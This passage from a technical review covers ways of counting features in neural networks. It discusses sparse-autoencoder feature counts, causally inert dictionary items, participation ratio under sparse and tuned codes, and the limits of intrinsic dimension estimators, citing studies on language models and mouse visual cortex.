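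In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use the dictionary to count features. They calculate each item's share by adding up its strength over many inputs and dividing by the total for all items. They then apply the effective rank formula to these shares instead of variance shares, and call the result the number of effective features. It can exceed N because the dictionary has more than N items. They first tried covariance eigenvalues, but a count based on those can never exceed N. The participation ratio formula would also work on the dictionary shares, although it would give rare items less weight.

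In tests on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five units, the counts from the autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with counts calculated directly from the networks' weights. The method was then applied to Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers have 512 units. In one feed-forward layer, about 21,000 dictionary items were active at some point. The paper's text gives the effective number as 5,600, while a figure caption gives 10,000. Both are at least ten times the highest participation ratio the layer could have.

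The discrepancy matters less than it might seem because the absolute count depends on the autoencoder. In a test with a small network, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if it was weak. Bereska and colleagues attribute the continued rise to the autoencoder splitting single features into several items. They recommend using the counts only to compare networks measured with identical settings.

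The method also does not fully solve the problem of unequal variance. Rare or weak features have small shares, so a network could use 1,000 features and have an effective number of only 50. An autoencoder may also fail to find a feature. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, it learns by minimizing squared reconstruction error, and representing high-variance features reduces that error more. Missing a feature that explains 5% of the variance raises the error only slightly, even if half of the network's answers depend on that feature.

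A dictionary item can also match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal compared a good autoencoder, which allowed four active items per input, with a degraded one that allowed 13. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and the best-matching item's was at least 0.90. He then presented each feature alone and checked whether the matching item became active. He called the item *causally inert* if it never did, since switching it off could then have no effect.

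| Autoencoder | Features tested | Recovered | Recovered but inert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, good | 22 | 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, degraded | 22 | 18 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 83 | 7 | 1 |

Bal's abstract gives a much higher figure, 77%, for the degraded autoencoder. That figure comes from an earlier run in which 17 of the 22 best-matching items were inert, but only one of those 17 passed the 0.90 cutoff.

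All the inert matches in the toy network came from superposition. The network stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one item for each pair. An item's strength cannot be negative, so the item was active for one feature and never for its opposite, even though the cosine was above 0.999 in the good autoencoder. When Bal forced the item to a negative value, the network's output for the second feature rose. So the network used that direction for both features, and a count of dictionary items could miss one of them.

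The results for GPT-2 small are less certain. Bal tested 83 concepts, such as astronomy and law, and estimated each concept's direction from eight prompts about it and eight that were not. He lowered the cutoff to 0.5 because these estimates are rough, but still only seven concepts passed, so we can infer little from the one inert match about how common such matches are. The same dictionary item was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary may fail to separate unrelated features, or the rough estimates may have caused the overlap.

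Better autoencoders may solve some of these problems, but they cannot recover features that a layer has already merged. If the last-layer activations of a classifier for cats and dogs have collapsed to two points, no dictionary can show whether the network relied on ears, fur or both. To find out, researchers would have to study earlier layers or change the ears and fur in the pictures separately and see how the answers change.

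## When can a network use few features and still score high?

A network that uses few features can have a high participation ratio if it spreads each feature over many directions, and a trained network can do this even with a single property of its input. Noise also raises the ratio, and leftovers of the random initial weights can too, as in the lazy networks on the torus.

### Sparse activity

Suppose exactly one of a layer's N units is active on each input, with an activation of 1, and every unit is active equally often. Each unit then has a mean of 1/N and a variance of 1/N − 1/N². Two different units are never active together, so their covariance is −1/N². If I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones, the covariance matrix is

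$$C = \frac{1}{N}I - \frac{1}{N^2}J$$

The total activity is always 1, so there is no variance in the direction in which all units rise together. The variance in each of the N − 1 perpendicular directions is 1/N. The participation ratio is therefore N − 1, even if the inputs differ in only one property. For example, a layer that encodes compass heading with one unit per degree has a participation ratio of 359.

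The ratio would also be N − 1 if a random half of the units were active on each input, so sparse activity is not necessary for a high value. Its effect is to rule out low ones. Suppose a fraction f of the units is active on each input, all with equal strength, and every unit is active equally often. Let s be the fraction of active units that two randomly chosen inputs share. After centring, the cosine between their activation vectors is (s − f)/(1 − f). The average of s is f, and since s is at most 1, the average of s² is also at most f. The mean squared cosine is therefore at most f/(1 − f), so

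$$\mathrm{PR} \ge \frac{1}{f} - 1$$

When half the units are active on each input, the ratio can be as low as 1, because two halves of the layer could take turns being active. When 1% are active, the ratio is at least 99. This minimum no longer holds if some units are active much more often than others. For example, if one unit of a thousand responds to 90% of the inputs and the rest share the other 10%, with only one unit active per input, the ratio is 4.4.

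It is easy to get this relationship backwards, because a common measure of sparse activity uses the same formula as the participation ratio. Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, applied the *Treves–Rolls sparseness index* to a network that converts pictures of handwritten digits into simulated nerve impulses. For a unit that responds to M images with firing rates r₁, …, r_M, the index is

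$$\frac{1-a}{1-1/M}, \qquad a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Multiplying a by M gives (Σr)²/Σr², which is the participation ratio formula with firing rates in place of eigenvalues. The result is the effective number of images the unit responds to. If each of N units responds to a different one of N images, this number is 1, the minimum, for every unit and the sparseness index is 100%, while the layer's participation ratio is N − 1, one below the maximum for N units.

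### Autoencoders and the visual cortex

In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder* (2024), Amil, Freire and Verschure trained networks with 1,000 hidden units to reconstruct images from a simulated arena. The networks modeled the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and were not tools for finding features in another network. The "dense" networks were trained only to reconstruct the images, while the "sparse" networks also had a penalty on their hidden activity.

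The eigenvalues of the dense networks fell roughly as 1/i, where i is the eigenvalue's rank from largest to smallest, while those of the sparse networks were almost equal. In a layer of this size, that gives a participation ratio of roughly 34 for the dense networks and 1,000 for the sparse ones. Yet a linear decoder could read position in the arena about equally well from both kinds of network, so the extra dimensions did not come from more information about position.

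Much of the difference comes from the penalty, which pushed the units to be equally active and uncorrelated. That comes close to requiring equal eigenvalues, so the experiment is weak evidence that sparse activity alone raises the ratio. It is more useful as an example of how a network can divide up one property. When Amil and colleagues trained the networks on sounds that differed mainly in frequency, each unit of the sparse network came to respond to a narrow band of frequencies, and the bands together covered the whole range. The dense networks did not develop such bands.

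Real brains seem to lie between these extremes. In *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020), Humphries argues that pure sparse coding predicts that all dimensions of cortical activity matter about equally, because no combination of neurons should be active together more consistently than any other. He compares this prediction with recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that viewed 2,800 natural images. The variance of the i-th principal component instead followed a power law, falling roughly as 1/i, and Humphries calls the activity "medium-dimensional". In *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026), Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues reanalysed the data from one mouse and found a participation ratio of about 140, compared with the 2,799 that equal eigenvalues would have given.

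*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the single power law and concludes that the activity has substantially fewer dimensions. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives the revised exponents as about 0.5 for the first ten eigenvalues and 1.2 for the rest. If the two power laws meet at the tenth eigenvalue, the revision lowers the number of components needed for 90% of the variance from about 1,200 to 740, but raises the participation ratio from about 44 to 67 because the largest eigenvalues become more equal.

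### One angle in many directions

A layer can also spread one property over many directions if its units respond to overlapping ranges of values. Suppose the inputs differ only in an angle θ, which takes all values equally often, and each unit has a preferred angle φ. The preferred angles are evenly spaced round the circle. With *cosine tuning*, a unit's activation is

$$\cos(\theta - \varphi) = \cos\varphi\cos\theta + \sin\varphi\sin\theta$$

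Every unit's activation is a weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ, so the activity traces a flat circle. The activity varies equally in two directions, so the participation ratio is 2 however many units there are.

With *Gaussian tuning*, the activation is a bell-shaped bump of width σ around the preferred angle. We can write such a bump as a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on round the circle. The wave that repeats k times has a height proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2), so its variance is proportional to exp(−σ²k²). De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, derive these eigenvalues. Each k contributes two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and centring removes k = 0. Therefore

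$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(2\sum_{k\ge1} e^{-\sigma^2k^2}\right)^2}{2\sum_{k\ge1} e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}} \approx \frac{\left(\sqrt{\pi}/\sigma - 1\right)^2}{\sqrt{\pi/2}/\sigma - 1}$$

For a width of 0.1 radians, or about 6°, this is 16.72²/11.53, or about 24. These are the values for a layer of 1,000 units:

| Tuning to the angle | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 2 |
| Gaussian, width 0.5 radians | 4.3 |
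| Gaussian, width 0.1 radians | 24 |
| Gaussian, width 0.05 radians | 49 |
| Gaussian, width 0.01 radians | 250 |

For narrow bumps, halving the width about doubles the participation ratio. De and Chaudhuri show that the shape of the bump matters little. When each unit responds to only a small part of the range, the variance must spread over many directions.

The effect is much stronger with several variables. If a layer has separate groups of units for two independent angles, each with a tuning width of 0.1, the participation ratio is about 48. If every unit instead responds to a particular combination of the two angles, it is about 630. De and Chaudhuri prove that the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance grows exponentially with the number of variables. In one of their examples, with eight variables and broad tuning, it takes more than 600,000 components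 to capture 95% of the variance.

### One feature or many?

All the layers in the table have an intrinsic dimension of one, because the angle alone determines the activity. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, contrast this with the *embedding dimension*, the number of directions in which the activity extends. The participation ratio is one measure of the embedding dimension. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the neurons encode, and that the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes those variables. In mice, for example, the activity of neurons that track head direction forms a ring so twisted that its embedding dimension is much larger than one.

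The embedding affects what the next layer can compute, because each unit there starts from a weighted sum of the activations. With cosine tuning, any such sum is a single smooth wave round the circle, so a unit with a threshold can pick out only one continuous range of angles. With narrow Gaussian tuning, it can respond to north and south but not to east and west. But what the network then learns about one angle hardly carries over to angles more than a few tuning widths away. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe the same trade-off, in which a high embedding dimension makes information easier to extract but can harm generalization.

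The angle can reasonably be counted as one feature, because it is a single property of the input and the activation of every unit can be predicted from it. A classifier that relies only on this angle will fail when the angle is misleading, whether its participation ratio is 2 or 250. The value of 24 is therefore a misleading count of the features the network relies on.

But "points north" and "points east" are also properties of the input, and the network may use them separately. With one unit per degree, later layers could attach an unrelated response to each of the 360 directions. Removing one unit would then destroy only one response, and a full explanation of the network would have to list all 360 responses. If the aim is to estimate how much there is to explain, counting many features seems more reasonable.

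The number of features the network uses here depends more on the later layers than on the shape of the activity. If the later layers extract only cos θ and sin θ from a Gaussian code, they use two of its directions, and the remaining variance has no effect on the output. They use many directions if they treat each small range of angles differently. The layer's participation ratio is 24 in both cases, so we would have to examine the later layers or change the activity to distinguish the two cases.

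### Estimating the intrinsic dimension instead

Someone who prefers to count the angle once could estimate the intrinsic dimension. A popular estimator, *TwoNN*, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If the points are spread randomly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within a small distance r of any one of them grows as r^d, and the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/d, so the estimate of d is one divided by that average. The related *maximum-likelihood estimator* uses more neighbours.

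Fadanni and colleagues developed a method that compares distances between all pairs of points in small neighbourhoods and discards neighbourhoods that are too curved or fit the expected pattern poorly. They tested it on artificial recordings with a known number of dimensions:

| True dimension | Maximum likelihood | TwoNN | Local method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
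| 20 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
| 40 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 29.3 |

The two common estimators gave lower values for 40 dimensions than for 20, so they could rank two networks in the wrong order. The local method did much better, although it gave only 17.4 for 40 dimensions when the data were strongly distorted.

Estimates can also be too high. *IdEst* (2026) describes a test on points spaced evenly along a helix, which has an intrinsic dimension of one. Each point's two nearest neighbours, one on each side, are almost equally far away. As the number of points grows, the logarithm of the ratio of these two distances approaches zero and the TwoNN estimate goes to infinity. An estimator based on the shortest network of lines connecting all the points gave the correct dimension.

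Fadanni and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on 20 simple tasks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction of a stimulus, and its activity formed a curved cone. Two numbers, the time and the response angle, locate a point on this surface. The local method gave an intrinsic dimension of 2.35, but TwoNN gave 7.03 because of small-scale noise. Across all the tasks, the participation ratio ranged from about 1 to 5 and varied between networks trained on the same task. In the decision-making tasks, it was uncorrelated with the local estimate.

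Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension d cannot increase from one layer to the next if the layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L. All points within a distance r of an input then land within Lr of its output, so the ball of radius Lr around the output contains at least as much of the data as the ball of radius r around the input. As r shrinks, the amount of data in a ball scales as r^d, so d cannot be larger after the layer than before it. Standard layers meet the condition, at least when their inputs are bounded.

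Yet nearly every study that estimates intrinsic dimension layer by layer finds a rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed this rise in three language models, using TwoNN and a variant. The estimates therefore do not track the true value, even as a consistent underestimate. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues' work has the same problem. They found that ReLU steps slightly raised the estimated intrinsic dimension in image classifiers, but a ReLU cannot raise the true value because it never moves two points further apart.

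The estimates may still reflect a real change at the scale of the sample. A very narrow ribbon looks like a line when the sampled points are far apart. If a layer widens the ribbon, the estimate rises from about 1 to 2, although the ribbon was always two-dimensional. The true dimension can also be useless in practice. Schulte and Rügamer point out that it is zero for every layer of a language model, because the possible texts can be listed one by one and such a set of separate points has dimension zero.

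They then found that, in the language models and in several image classifiers, the estimates rose and fell through the layers in much the same way as the entropy behind the effective rank. This resemblance suggests, but does not prove, that common intrinsic dimension estimates may largely measure how widely the variance is spread, which the participation ratio already measures.
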